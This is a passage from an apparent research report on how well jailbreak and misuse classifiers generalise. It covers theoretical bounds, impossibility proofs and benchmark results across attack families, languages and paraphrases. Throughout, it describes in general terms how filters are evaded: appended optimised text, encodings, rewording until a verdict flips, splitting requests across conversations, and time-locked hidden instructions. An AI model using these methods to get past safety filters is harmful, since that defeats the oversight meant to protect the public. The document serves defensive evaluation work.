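To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The error of h on T is at most the error of h* on T plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there. By the definition of divergence, they disagree on T at most ½d more often than on S. On S, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound. If a developer estimates the divergence from samples, the bound gains another term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

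The toy example shows why the divergence matters. If we leave out the innocent chemistry questions for simplicity, half of S consists of attacks with both the mark and the content, and half of harmless requests with neither. T has the same harmless requests, but its attacks lack the mark. A classifier that blocks on the mark and one that blocks on the content agree on everything in S, so the training data give no reason to prefer either. They disagree on the attacks in T, which make up half of it, so ½d equals 0.5.

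Both classifiers have zero error on S, and λ is also zero because the content classifier is perfect in both domains. The bound is therefore 0.5 for each classifier. The mark classifier's error on T reaches 0.5 because it misses every attack, and attacks are half the cases. The content classifier makes no errors on T. The bound limits how large a classifier's error on T can be, but it can't be used to predict the actual error.

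The same looseness appears in real data. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can estimate a divergence of this kind by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. The divergence is larger when the domains are easier to tell apart. Fomin's dataset classifier was 96.6% accurate, which suggests that his datasets are far apart. Yet his probe was 96.7% accurate on one held-out dataset and 43% on another.

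Developers also can't estimate the divergence for a jailbreak technique that doesn't exist yet, because the estimate requires examples from T, even if they are unlabelled. T isn't fixed either. An adaptive attacker, one who changes method in response to the defence, will look for requests that the classifier gets wrong, which pushes the error towards the ceiling.

### When the model understands more than the filter

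A classifier learns a shortcut because it works on the training data, so better examples can reduce the problem. Other misses happen because the filter can't interpret a request that the guarded model can. A filter has to check all traffic, so developers want it to be small and cheap to run. The guarded model, which is larger, may be able to interpret a rare language, an unusual encoding or a hint from much earlier in a conversation that the filter can't. In the toy classifier, c would be 0 for the filter even though the guarded model can detect the dangerous content. More labelled examples won't help if the filter can't compute c.

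The missing capability can be as basic as reading the input format. Two of Meta's filters that Fomin tested, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, can't represent the format that AI agents use to call software tools, so they couldn't score attacks hidden in tool output. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, which can read the format, caught 98.9% of one held-out set of these attacks, while the same kind of probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

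Activation probes narrow the gap by using the guarded model's activations, and exchange classifiers narrow it by taking the model's answer into account. But access to the model's understanding isn't enough if the training data reward something else. When Wang and colleagues asked three of their models whether requests were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, including on the two datasets where the probes had failed, so the probes had not used information that was available. The models' accuracy may be slightly inflated, because the datasets are public and could have been in their training data.

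The gap is also limited in a way that helps the defender. A disguise is useful only if the model can understand the disguised request and still answer it well, which Claude Opus 4 often failed to do in the tests by Cunningham and colleagues. Disguises will presumably degrade the answers of more capable models less, so a filter that is adequate for today's model may not be adequate for its successor.

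### Is perfect filtering possible?

Two groups of researchers have argued mathematically that no filter can be perfect. Their proofs concern the worst case, so the assumptions matter a lot.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with the problem of blocking programs that behave like malware. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines or to texts of limited length, though recognising malware is still hard in practice.

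Their second argument covers texts of limited length. For any text A that an output filter would allow and any text B that it would block, some rule swaps the two. If the model applies that rule to B, it writes A, and a user who knows the rule can recover B. A filter that has to stop B in every form must therefore also stop A. The same reasoning applies to every other text, so the filter must allow everything or nothing.

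The conclusion follows from three assumptions:

- The model can carry out any transformation that the user specifies.
- The filter doesn't know which transformation the user has in mind.
- A transformed text counts as forbidden if the user can turn it back into a forbidden one.

The first is too strong for a model on its own, since models make mistakes with complicated transformations, but a model that can run code comes much closer to meeting it. The argument also relies on a rule written specifically for A and B, and someone who could write that rule would usually have B already. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would need a general method such as encryption. Encrypted text seldom looks like a normal answer, so a developer could block whatever the filter can't read, though this would also block some legitimate uses. A filter that sees the request may also detect the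 instruction to transform the answer.

Third, even a filter that judged every text correctly would miss an attack split into harmless pieces, if it checked only one conversation at a time. A user can ask for each piece in a separate conversation and combine them afterwards, though many people wouldn't know how the pieces fit together.

The researchers conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem, where perfect protection is rare and people manage the risk. They recommend controlling access and monitoring users. A developer could also restrict a model to a list of approved inputs or outputs, which would stop unexpected answers but make the model much less useful.

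*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, because of the capability gap, some models can be given harmful prompts that no much faster prompt filter can tell from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are a cryptographic tool that lets someone quickly lock a message so that nobody can open it without a set amount of computing time, even with many computers working in parallel. The harmful prompt contains an instruction locked this way, which the model has time to open but the filter doesn't.

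This theorem has several conditions:

- Innocent prompts must vary enough for a locked message to pass as ordinary variation.
- The filter can't use the model's internals when it checks a prompt.
- The model is one that the researchers constructed for the proof, and it looks for locked instructions and follows them.

The last condition most limits the theorem's practical meaning. The theorem shows only that a fast external filter cannot protect some models, not that Claude or Gemini is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite a 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts through a flaw that people had considered theoretical.

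They also prove that even a filter with far more computing time can fail if the model and the attacker share a secret key, though this requires the model to be working with the attacker. For output filters, they show that there can be a model and a standard of harm for which no efficient filter separates harmful answers from safe ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model. This result applies where harm is hard to judge from the text, as with a business plan whose damage appears only once someone carries it out. It is less relevant to an answer that openly explains how to make a weapon.

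The theorem about fast prompt filters doesn't cover a filter as capable as the model it guards. Ball and colleagues doubt that anyone would want such a filter, since a developer with a trustworthy model that capable could use it in place of the original. The objection that a filter takes too much computation applies less to activation probes, which reuse the guarded model's own computation. Probes also fall outside the theorem because they read the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude from the theorem that safety can't come from filters without access to those internals.

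None of these proofs gives a miss rate. A filter can fail in the worst case and still stop nearly all the attacks that people send.

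## How well do classifiers block attack methods they were not trained on?

Researchers test this by leaving some attacks out of a classifier's training data and measuring how many of them it blocks. The results depend heavily on how much those attacks differ from the ones in the training data. Classifiers usually do well on altered versions of techniques they were trained on. When whole families of techniques are left out of training, the same classifier can block over 95% of attacks from one family and almost none from another.

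### Altered versions of known attacks

Before Anthropic trained a classifier on the jailbreak in the Amazon report, researchers had tried the same approach on a small scale. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024) introduced RapidResponseBench, a benchmark for how well a defence adapts after seeing a few examples of a new attack. The models it used are now old, but the design is still useful.

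The benchmark has six jailbreak strategies: having another model refine a prompt until it works, nesting the request inside a different task, asking the model to relax its rules, filling a long prompt with examples of compliance, escalating over several turns, and encoding the request. The researchers tested them on GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each protected by Llama Guard 2, an input classifier from Meta.

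In the main test, each defence saw one successful example per strategy. One example is very little to train on, so the researchers used proliferation, which means generating many variants of an observed jailbreak. A language model summarised the strategy in the example and then wrote prompts that applied it to other harmful goals, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. Five defences used the results:

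- **Guard fine-tuning** trains Llama Guard 2 further on the variants, along with an equal number of harmless prompts.
- **Text-pattern filters** block any prompt that matches one of a set of patterns written by a language model.
- **An embedding classifier** turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its content, and fits a simple classifier to those numbers.
- **A few-shot guard** leaves Llama Guard 2 unchanged but shows it the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt.
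- **A defence prompt** adds a reminder to the user's message, worded to neutralise similar attacks.

Fine-tuning the guard worked best. It cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on altered versions of those strategies. If 1,000 attacks of each kind had succeeded before, about 4 of the first kind and 64 of the second would still succeed. These figures are based on attack success rates, so the guard's miss rate could be higher.

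Text-pattern filters also did very well on the original strategies, cutting attack success more than 15-fold after one example. On the altered versions, they and the embedding classifier lost much more effectiveness than the fine-tuned guard did. This makes sense for the filters, since a pattern that matches one wording can easily miss another.

More varied training examples made the fine-tuned guard much better at blocking attacks. Its average attack success rate across both test sets fell from 12% with no generated variants to about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers repeated examples to keep the training set the same size, so the improvement came from more varied data rather than more training. Attack success rates for the text-pattern filters and the embedding classifier only roughly halved. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped the fine-tuned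 guard. Its rate was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, though it did not fall steadily as the models became more capable.

Some of the variants were poor. In one published example, the model was supposed to write an encoded request about breaking into a network, but the decoded text was about ensuring secure access to one. A guard trained on many examples like this could learn to treat encoding itself as a sign of an attack, which would help it catch attacks that use a new encoding but also make it block harmless encoded text.

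After fine-tuning, the guard refused only slightly more harmless prompts. However, the researchers had set its threshold to keep refusals steady, and they tested it on WildChat, which also supplied its harmless training examples. They acknowledge that adapting to that dataset may explain part of the good result, so refusals could rise more on other traffic.

The larger limitation is that the benchmark's "out-of-distribution" test set contains only variants of strategies the defence had already been trained on, such as versions with more examples or a different encoding. The 93.6% therefore shows how well training on a jailbreak protects against variants of it, not how well it protects against unrelated ones. It is also an average, and the results for each strategy appear only in charts, without exact figures.

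RapidResponseBench does not hold out whole families of attack from training, but other researchers have since run tests that do.

### Whole families

A held-out attack can still resemble attacks in the training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, on jailbreak types missing from its training data. It did almost perfectly on three of them, but all three belonged to the same group, and other members of that group were still in the training data.

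*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for another detector. When trained on one attack that adds machine-optimised text, the detector also caught a second attack of that kind. Detection also carried over between two attacks that reword the request persuasively. The study concludes that a detector needs examples of a similar type of attack, but not of the specific attack.

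*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of several detectors, using twelve jailbreak families and four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One detector was a linear probe trained on 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts. The harmful prompts were ordinary requests with no jailbreak applied, so the probe was not trained on any of the twelve families.

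The researchers set the probe's threshold to block either 1% or 5% of harmless prompts from real users. Averaged over the attack families, the probe blocked 19% to 42% of attacks at the 1% setting, depending on the guarded model, and 40% to 71% at the 5% setting. One family appends machine-optimised text to the request, and the probe blocked none of these attacks at the 1% setting on any of the four models. At the 5% setting, it blocked 47% of them on Mistral and almost none on the other models.

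These block rates can be low even though the probe's average AUC was between 0.88 and 0.95, because a high AUC means only that attacks usually score higher than harmless prompts, not that they score above the threshold. If every attack in a family scores higher than exactly 94% of harmless prompts, the AUC is 0.94, but a threshold that blocks only the highest-scoring 5% of harmless prompts misses every attack. Another detector, MTK, came close to this on Llama-2, where its block rate for the appended-text family rose from 11% to 100% as its false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

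MTK compares a prompt's activations with those from a reference bank of harmful and harmless prompts. A test of MTK provides the clearest evidence that a technique can cause misses by itself. Tehabsim and colleagues gave it 850 different harmful requests, with and without the appended text. On Llama-3, MTK blocked 96.9% of the plain requests and 0.7% of the same requests with the text added. On Llama-2, the figures were 93.5% and 11.2%. Because the requests were identical, differences in subject matter or labels can't explain the drop.

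The effect depended on the guarded model. Either way, MTK blocked over 99% of the requests on Mistral and missed most of them on Vicuna. A simple detector that measures how improbable a piece of text is also caught what the others missed. It blocked every attack in the original appended-text set on three of the models, but at the 5% setting it blocked only 12% to 25% of attacks across all twelve families.

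The natural remedy is to give the detector examples of the family it misses. Tehabsim and colleagues did this by replacing 200 of the 800 harmful prompts in MTK's reference bank with examples of the appended-text attack. They then reset the threshold to the 5% level:

| Guarded model | Appended-text family, before | After | Other eleven families, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
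| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the detector went from missing almost every attack in the new family to blocking all of them, and lost about seven points or less on the other attacks. A developer who tested only the new family would miss those losses. On Mistral, the change made the detector worse on every group of attacks, including the one it was meant to block.

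As a control, the researchers also replaced the same 200 prompts with other ordinary harmful requests. This made little difference on Llama-3 and Vicuna, so the new examples caused the losses there, rather than the swap itself. On Llama-2, the control lowered the block rate on the other families just as much, so the loss there is little evidence that the new examples caused it.

This result may not generalise far. The new examples replaced ordinary ones, and a developer who added them without removing any might lose less coverage. MTK is also unusual in that it looks for prompts that deviate from the normal pattern instead of learning directly what harm looks like. Still, the experiment shows that a detector can block a newly added attack at a high rate while its coverage elsewhere falls.

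### Whole datasets

Holding out a dataset is easier than holding out a technique family, because nobody has to decide which attacks are related. But a new dataset differs from the old ones in many ways at once.

In Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, researchers at IBM trained four classifiers on 18 public datasets and tested them on nine others. Three were small language models and the fourth, a random forest, looked only at which words a prompt contained. The false positive rates below follow from the precision figures and sample sizes in the study:

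| Classifier | Block rate, familiar datasets | Block rate, new datasets | False positive rate, familiar | False positive rate, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Random forest | 61.8% | 39.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

DeBERTa's block rate fell by only five points on attack methods it wasn't trained on, but it also blocked about seven times as large a share of harmless prompts, so the two block rates aren't directly comparable. At the earlier false positive rate it would miss more attacks, though the study doesn't show how many.

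The new datasets may also have contained little that was new. They had only 376 attacks, mostly role-play jailbreaks and direct harmful requests, and the training data had examples of both. Zizzo and colleagues offer two explanations. Public datasets may already represent the variety of jailbreaks well enough, in which case small classifiers are cost-effective. Or larger models may generalise better, but nobody has published data varied enough to show it. The results from Tehabsim and colleagues suggest that the second explanation is right about the variety of the data, since a single missing attack family can make such a difference.

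Fomin also found this false positive problem when he held out one dataset at a time. His probe on Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 0.8% of a test set of company emails when its training data included other emails from the same collection, and 17.4% when it included none. Across all the harmless datasets, the held-out false positive rate was 6.8%, and the probe caught 71% of jailbreaks. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut false positives to 3.7% but also cut the share of jailbreaks caught to 60%.

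Fomin also tried leaving out whole categories of attack. If two datasets in a category have a lot in common, removing both should lower accuracy much more than removing one at a time. This happened with plain harmful requests, where accuracy fell from 71.1% when datasets were removed one at a time to 44.6% when they were removed together. For the two jailbreak datasets, it fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%, so having one in the training data had barely helped the classifier detect the other. One consists largely of English role-play and the other of jailbreaks in several languages, so they may share few features. This is weak evidence, because some of the mixed datasets also contained jailbreaks.

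### New techniques, old benchmarks or different labels?

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that some classifiers did far worse on newly written prompts than on public ones. He tested ten open guard models, which are language models trained to act as classifiers, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 that he had written for the study. These are the results for five of them:

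| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | False positive rate, all prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 12% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 34% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 3% |

Accuracy counts both harmful prompts blocked and harmless ones allowed. The public set included hundreds of harmless conversations, while 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, so the two columns measure somewhat different things. That difference doesn't explain the drop for Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, because Young's totals imply that it blocked about 90% of the harmful public prompts and roughly a third of the harmful new ones.

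Ranking classifiers by how little their accuracy drops between the two sets is misleading, because coin flips would score about 50% on both and show no drop. Young singles out IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B as the model that generalises best because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. But it was right only about half the time on both sets, wrongly blocked a third of harmless prompts and, in 11% of cases, answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict.

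One possible explanation for Qwen3Guard's drop is benchmark contamination, meaning that its training data included the test prompts or close copies of them. This is plausible because most of the public attacks had been online since 2022 or 2023, and developers collect such prompts for training. But Young acknowledges that he can't prove it, and nobody has checked directly by comparing his test prompts with Qwen3Guard's training data.

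Part of the drop may come from disagreement over which prompts a guard should block. Young's new prompts include one from a bereaved customer asking for a refund after the deadline and one asking which household chemicals should never be mixed. He counts a guard as wrong if it allows prompts in these categories. Many people would call the first a matter for the shop and the second a safety question, so a guard that allows them may be following its developer's policy correctly.

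The same classifier can score very differently depending on how borderline prompts are labeled. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats controversial prompts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives an average F1 score of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct). That average uses the better mode for each benchmark, which was strict on five and loose on two. The published figures imply that switching to the loose mode added about 13 points on those two.

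Most of the new prompts are plain requests presented as research or business, so they change the framing and don't use a technique that was new to the guards. Young's study is therefore good evidence that high scores on public benchmarks don't carry over to other prompts, but weak evidence about orthogonal attacks. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about eight points, and Young wrote it himself to find weaknesses.

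*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a classifier from the company ProtectAI got an F1 score of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, but 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts it hadn't seen. The paper takes this as evidence of contamination, memorisation and a complete failure to generalise.

Fomin's results suggest another explanation. In his tests, the same ProtectAI classifier caught 74% of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract hidden information, but none of the plain harmful requests. It was built to detect prompt injection, which involves attempts to manipulate a model, rather than harmful topics. The harmful prompts in JBB-Behaviors are mostly plain requests, so one would expect the classifier to score zero on them whether or not it had memorised the other benchmark.

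Some organisations now keep their test attacks secret. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, covers eight categories of attack but doesn't disclose which attacks it uses, to stop developers from optimising for a known list. Secrecy deals with contamination, but outsiders can't check the labels or judge how far the attacks differ from a classifier's training data.

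These studies are evidence that classifiers are worse at blocking attacks that use techniques they weren't trained on, mainly because of the paired requests that Tehabsim and colleagues used. They don't show how much worse classifiers typically are, because the larger figures mix changes of technique with changes of style, purpose and labelling, and few studies hold the false positive rate fixed.

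### Classifiers that generalised well

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt. The study left each of four attack families out of the training data in turn. On average, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks, with no false positives.

AdvGuard's narrow task probably helps a lot. All four attack families have the same aim, so AdvGuard can learn to recognise it even when the method changes. A classifier for biology or cybersecurity has to cover many different aims, some of which closely resemble legitimate work. The harmless prompts in the test were also easier to classify because they came from the same pool as those used for training. A change of source can matter a lot even when the aim is narrow. On attempts to extract a secret password, Fomin's probe was 99.5%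 accurate when it had trained on the same dataset and 79.4% accurate when it hadn't.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports good generalisation on a broader task. The method adjusts parts of the guarded model so that the model itself rejects attacks, instead of using a separate classifier. When trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when the training data also included human-written and machine-optimised jailbreaks. It rejected 98.3% when trained only on human-written jailbreaks and 97.2% when trained only on machine-optimised ones.

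This seems to contradict the results from Tehabsim and colleagues, whose probe was also trained on plain harmful requests and missed most attacks at the 1% setting. However, the methods and test attacks differ, and changing the model's own behaviour may make better use of what it has learned. The false positives may matter just as much. AttentionSwitch passed 98.5% of benign prompts, but each version also had an over-refusal rate of 10% to 11%, presumably on harmless prompts that look harmful.

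Tehabsim and colleagues show that a probe's block rate can depend heavily on the harmless prompts used to set its threshold. When they set the threshold on a tidy collection of written instructions, aiming for 5% false positives, the probe blocked 95% of attacks on Llama-2. At the same threshold, it also blocked about 20% of harmless requests from real users. After they reset the threshold to keep false positives on real traffic near 5%, the probe blocked 70.5% of attacks.

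## What happens when a harmful request arrives in an unfamiliar framing?

A user can reframe a harmful request without encoding it or splitting it up, for instance by writing it in another language, turning it into a story or giving it a professional purpose. These changes can be harder to detect than known jailbreaks. The Google DeepMind probe, for example, missed far more requests written as stories than attacks built with published jailbreaks.

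A classifier can miss a harmful request in an unfamiliar framing for two reasons, which need different remedies. Often the framing leaves the meaning unchanged. A request for help making a weapon means the same thing in Swahili as in English, so a classifier that misses the Swahili version has failed to generalise. But some framings make the request ambiguous. Someone who wants help finding a flaw in a piece of software may intend to repair it or to break in, and two careful people could label the request differently. Someone has to decide how to label such requests before more training examples can help.

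### The same request in another language

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested the effect of language on 1,220 recorded steps in which an AI agent is about to act, for example in a banking or travel application, and a guard model has to allow or block the action. To isolate that effect, they translated only the user's instruction into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and kept the agent's history, the action and the correct label the same. As controls, they reworded the instruction in English in six ways and, in a separate test, changed only its spacing to measure how often verdicts change when the wording stays the same.

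ShieldAgent, a guard built specifically for agents, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the instruction was in Swahili, compared with 1.6% when only the spacing differed. The 19 guards didn't all err in the same direction:

- Nemotron Nano 9B, a small open model, blocked 54% of unsafe actions with the English instruction and about 47% with the Amharic one.
- The larger Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked slightly more unsafe actions in Amharic, but its false positive rate rose by 5 points.
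- ShieldAgent improved on balance. In Swahili its false positive rate fell by 5.3 points and its block rate by only 0.6.

The strongest models' error rates changed by about a point or less across languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash's didn't change at all, but it also gave the same verdicts when the researchers deleted the instruction, because the agent's history contained everything it needed. A classifier that judges the request itself can't rely on that history. The instructions quoted in the study are also ordinary errands, such as finding a hotel, and the harm lies in the agent's action. The results therefore measure how much an irrelevant change affects a guard's verdicts, not how often it misses a harmful request in Amharic.

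Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested guards on harmful text itself, in eleven languages. Their harmful cases were hateful statements without slurs or swearing. The harmless ones resembled hate speech but had another purpose, such as quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. These are some of the results for two guards:

| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: hate missed | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
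| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 30.5% | 4.3% | 63.5% |
| Mandarin | 24.3% | 23.0% | 5.7% | 61.2% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

PolyGuard missed fewer harmful cases, but it also flagged most of the harmless ones. The two guards were about equally good at telling harmful cases from harmless ones as measured by AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and both guards scored between 0.77 and 0.87 in nine of the languages, 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi. Native speakers had little trouble recognizing the harm in the same cases.

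Neither a larger model nor training data in the right language was enough to prevent this. Qwen3Guard's smallest version had an average AUC of 0.65 in the nine better-served languages. The 8B version raised the average to 0.81 but gained almost nothing in Arabic or Hindi. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes a training set of 1.91 million exchanges in 17 languages, including Arabic and Hindi. The Latin spelling may explain part of the Hindi result, since Hindi normally uses another script, but can't explain the Arabic one.

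The table also shows why a false positive rate is misleading by itself. Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless cases in Hindi than in any other language, but it also missed three quarters of the hateful ones.

These figures are better evidence of how the languages rank than of how a guard would perform in its normal work, because developers built the guards to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech. Native speakers also wrote or checked the cases separately for each language, so the cases differ in content as well as language.

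In other tests, the main problem is that guards block harmless requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, covers two guards trained in 46 languages. The smaller one wrongly blocked 22% of harmless requests in English, 69% in Indic languages and 63% in Southeast Asian ones. Its miss rate for harmful requests also rose, from 0.3% in English to 5.8% in Indic languages and 8.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The report's text compares the 69% and 63% with a rate of 4.3% for English, but that figure comes from other benchmarks, so the comparison overstates the effect of language.

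The developers blame thin training data, saying that Indic and Southeast Asian languages have the smallest shares of harmful examples, but their own breakdown contradicts this. Harmful examples make up 29% of the data for Indic languages and 30% for Southeast Asian languages, but only 25% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the guard wrongly blocked just 22.5% of harmless requests. The cause must be something else, perhaps the quality of the translations.

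Whether a guard blocks too much or too little seems to depend on the guard as well as the language. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, Llama Guard 3 8B labeled both the prompt and the answer safe in 25% of cases where both were harmful, while Gemma 3 27B tended to flag too much. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) reports that three models behind a guard for Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, refused 73% of permitted prompts in dialect or colloquial speech, though the samples were small.

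Earlier attack research found that models' own refusals often fail in languages with little training data. But *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared 61 model configurations, without separate guards, and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in such languages. Scoring errors could explain some of this. *AfriGuard* (2026) points out that a model's answer in an African language may be unhelpful only because it is garbled or incomplete, and a tester who doesn't check the language quality could count it as a safe refusal.

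### The same meaning in other words

In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests, rewording within English had little effect. For every general-purpose guard, rewording changed the verdict at most 1.4 points more often than changing the spacing did. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) report much larger effects from paraphrase.

Researchers had a language model paraphrase chatbot answers, then had six open guards score only the answers, not the requests. Paraphrasing mostly changed verdicts in the more dangerous direction, from unsafe to safe. Depending on the guard, between 36% and 75% of the answers confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase rated safe, while fewer than 1% of those confidently rated safe had one rated unsafe.

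Much of the gap between the two studies may come from how they count changed verdicts. If each paraphrase of an answer has an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, the chance that at least one of 15 paraphrases changes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. The average rate matters more for an ordinary user, who words a request once, while the "at least one" rate is closer to what an attacker can achieve by rewording until something works.

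Some of the paraphrases probably also changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos used a language model to check that each one was equivalent to the original. When that model called two sentences equivalent, human raters agreed only 64% of the time, although the figure was higher for its most confident judgements. In one of their published pairs, an instruction to let nobody in counts as equivalent to preventing unauthorised access.

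As a remedy, they also tried training each guard to give similar scores to all paraphrases of the same answer. They then tested the guards on styles absent from the training data: Shakespearean English, legal jargon, melodrama and pirate talk. Among answers that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, the share whose verdict changed with the style fell for all six guards, from a range of 20–85% to 17–37%. Among answers confidently rated safe, the share rose for three of the six, including Llama Guard 3 8B, where it went from 6.5% to 10%. The training had made those three guards more likely to flag a harmless answer because of its style.

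A guard's verdict can change even when the wording of the request stays the same. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding these documents changed between 3% and 24% of verdicts on requests, depending on the guard. Most of the changes made the guard miss something it had previously caught.

### When people disagree about the label

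All of these tests depend on correct labels. In the French part of the hate speech test by Sabadin and colleagues, annotators judged 55% of the cases officially labelled harmless to be hateful. Three guards scored as well as or better than the annotators on this part, apparently because the annotators disagreed so much with the official labels.

Astroware's developers reviewed 1,420 apparent errors by their guard on English benchmarks. They concluded that the benchmark's label was wrong in 51.5% of cases, the guard was wrong in 45.6%, and 2.9% were ambiguous. They blamed the label for 77% of the apparent misses. Their examples include requests for a joke about men and a plan for world domination, both of which the benchmark labels harmful.

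The developers judged these cases by their own written policy, which has 2,940 subcategories. A policy that detailed covers nearly everything, which is probably why so few cases remained ambiguous. Another developer with a stricter policy could count many of the same "wrong labels" as real misses.

Disagreement also affects the score that a classifier learns. Suppose 100 annotators label the same request and 30 of them call it harmful. During training, each harmful label pushes the score s up in proportion to 1 − s, and each harmless label pushes it down in proportion to s. The pushes balance when

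30(1 − s) = 70s

which gives s = 0.3. The classifier then blocks the request if the threshold is 0.2 and passes it if the threshold is 0.5. If the developer has no policy on such requests, whoever sets the threshold has in effect written one.

### Four categories of cyber use

Anthropic has published its policy for Fable 5's cyber classifiers, which sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
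| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its security), developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
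| Benign use | Debugging, installing security patches, analysing logs, teaching | Allow, apart from false positives |

Both categories include activities that attackers and defenders share. Anthropic prohibits some activities because they help attackers far more than defenders, but acknowledges that defenders regularly use a few of them, such as techniques for evading security software. High-risk dual uses are part of security professionals' daily work. In both cases, Anthropic decided where to draw the line by weighing the benefits against the harms.

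To see how hard it is to apply such a line, consider five requests that the maintainer of a piece of software might make in one afternoon:

1. Explain why a famous flaw from the past was so serious.
2. Repair a flaw that a colleague has already found.
3. Look through some code for flaws that ordinary tools would catch.
4. Look through some code for flaws that only a top expert would catch.
5. Show that one of the flaws can be exploited.

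The first two are benign, the third is low-risk dual use, and the last two are high-risk. The Amazon researchers' technique got Fable 5 to do the third and fifth kinds of work.

The third and fourth requests could have the same wording, because a maintainer who asks for a check of the code doesn't know what is in it. They differ in which flaws the code contains and which of those flaws other models could find. A classifier that scores only the request can't detect this difference. An exchange classifier can also use the answer, but it would still need information about what other models can do.

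The right label for the same request can also change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have given attackers something new. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so Anthropic would put the attacker's gain at zero.

Developers also have their own reasons to change what their safeguards permit, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and Fable 5's biology classifier. A test set labeled before such a change would count newly permitted answers as misses.

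### What a wider block takes in

If attackers start presenting their requests as routine code review, the developer may want to block this framing. Real requests vary more, but suppose 10,000 have the same wording and 10 of those come from attackers. A classifier that sees only the text has to give all 10,000 the same score. At any threshold, it therefore blocks either all of them, including the 9,990 from legitimate users, or none.

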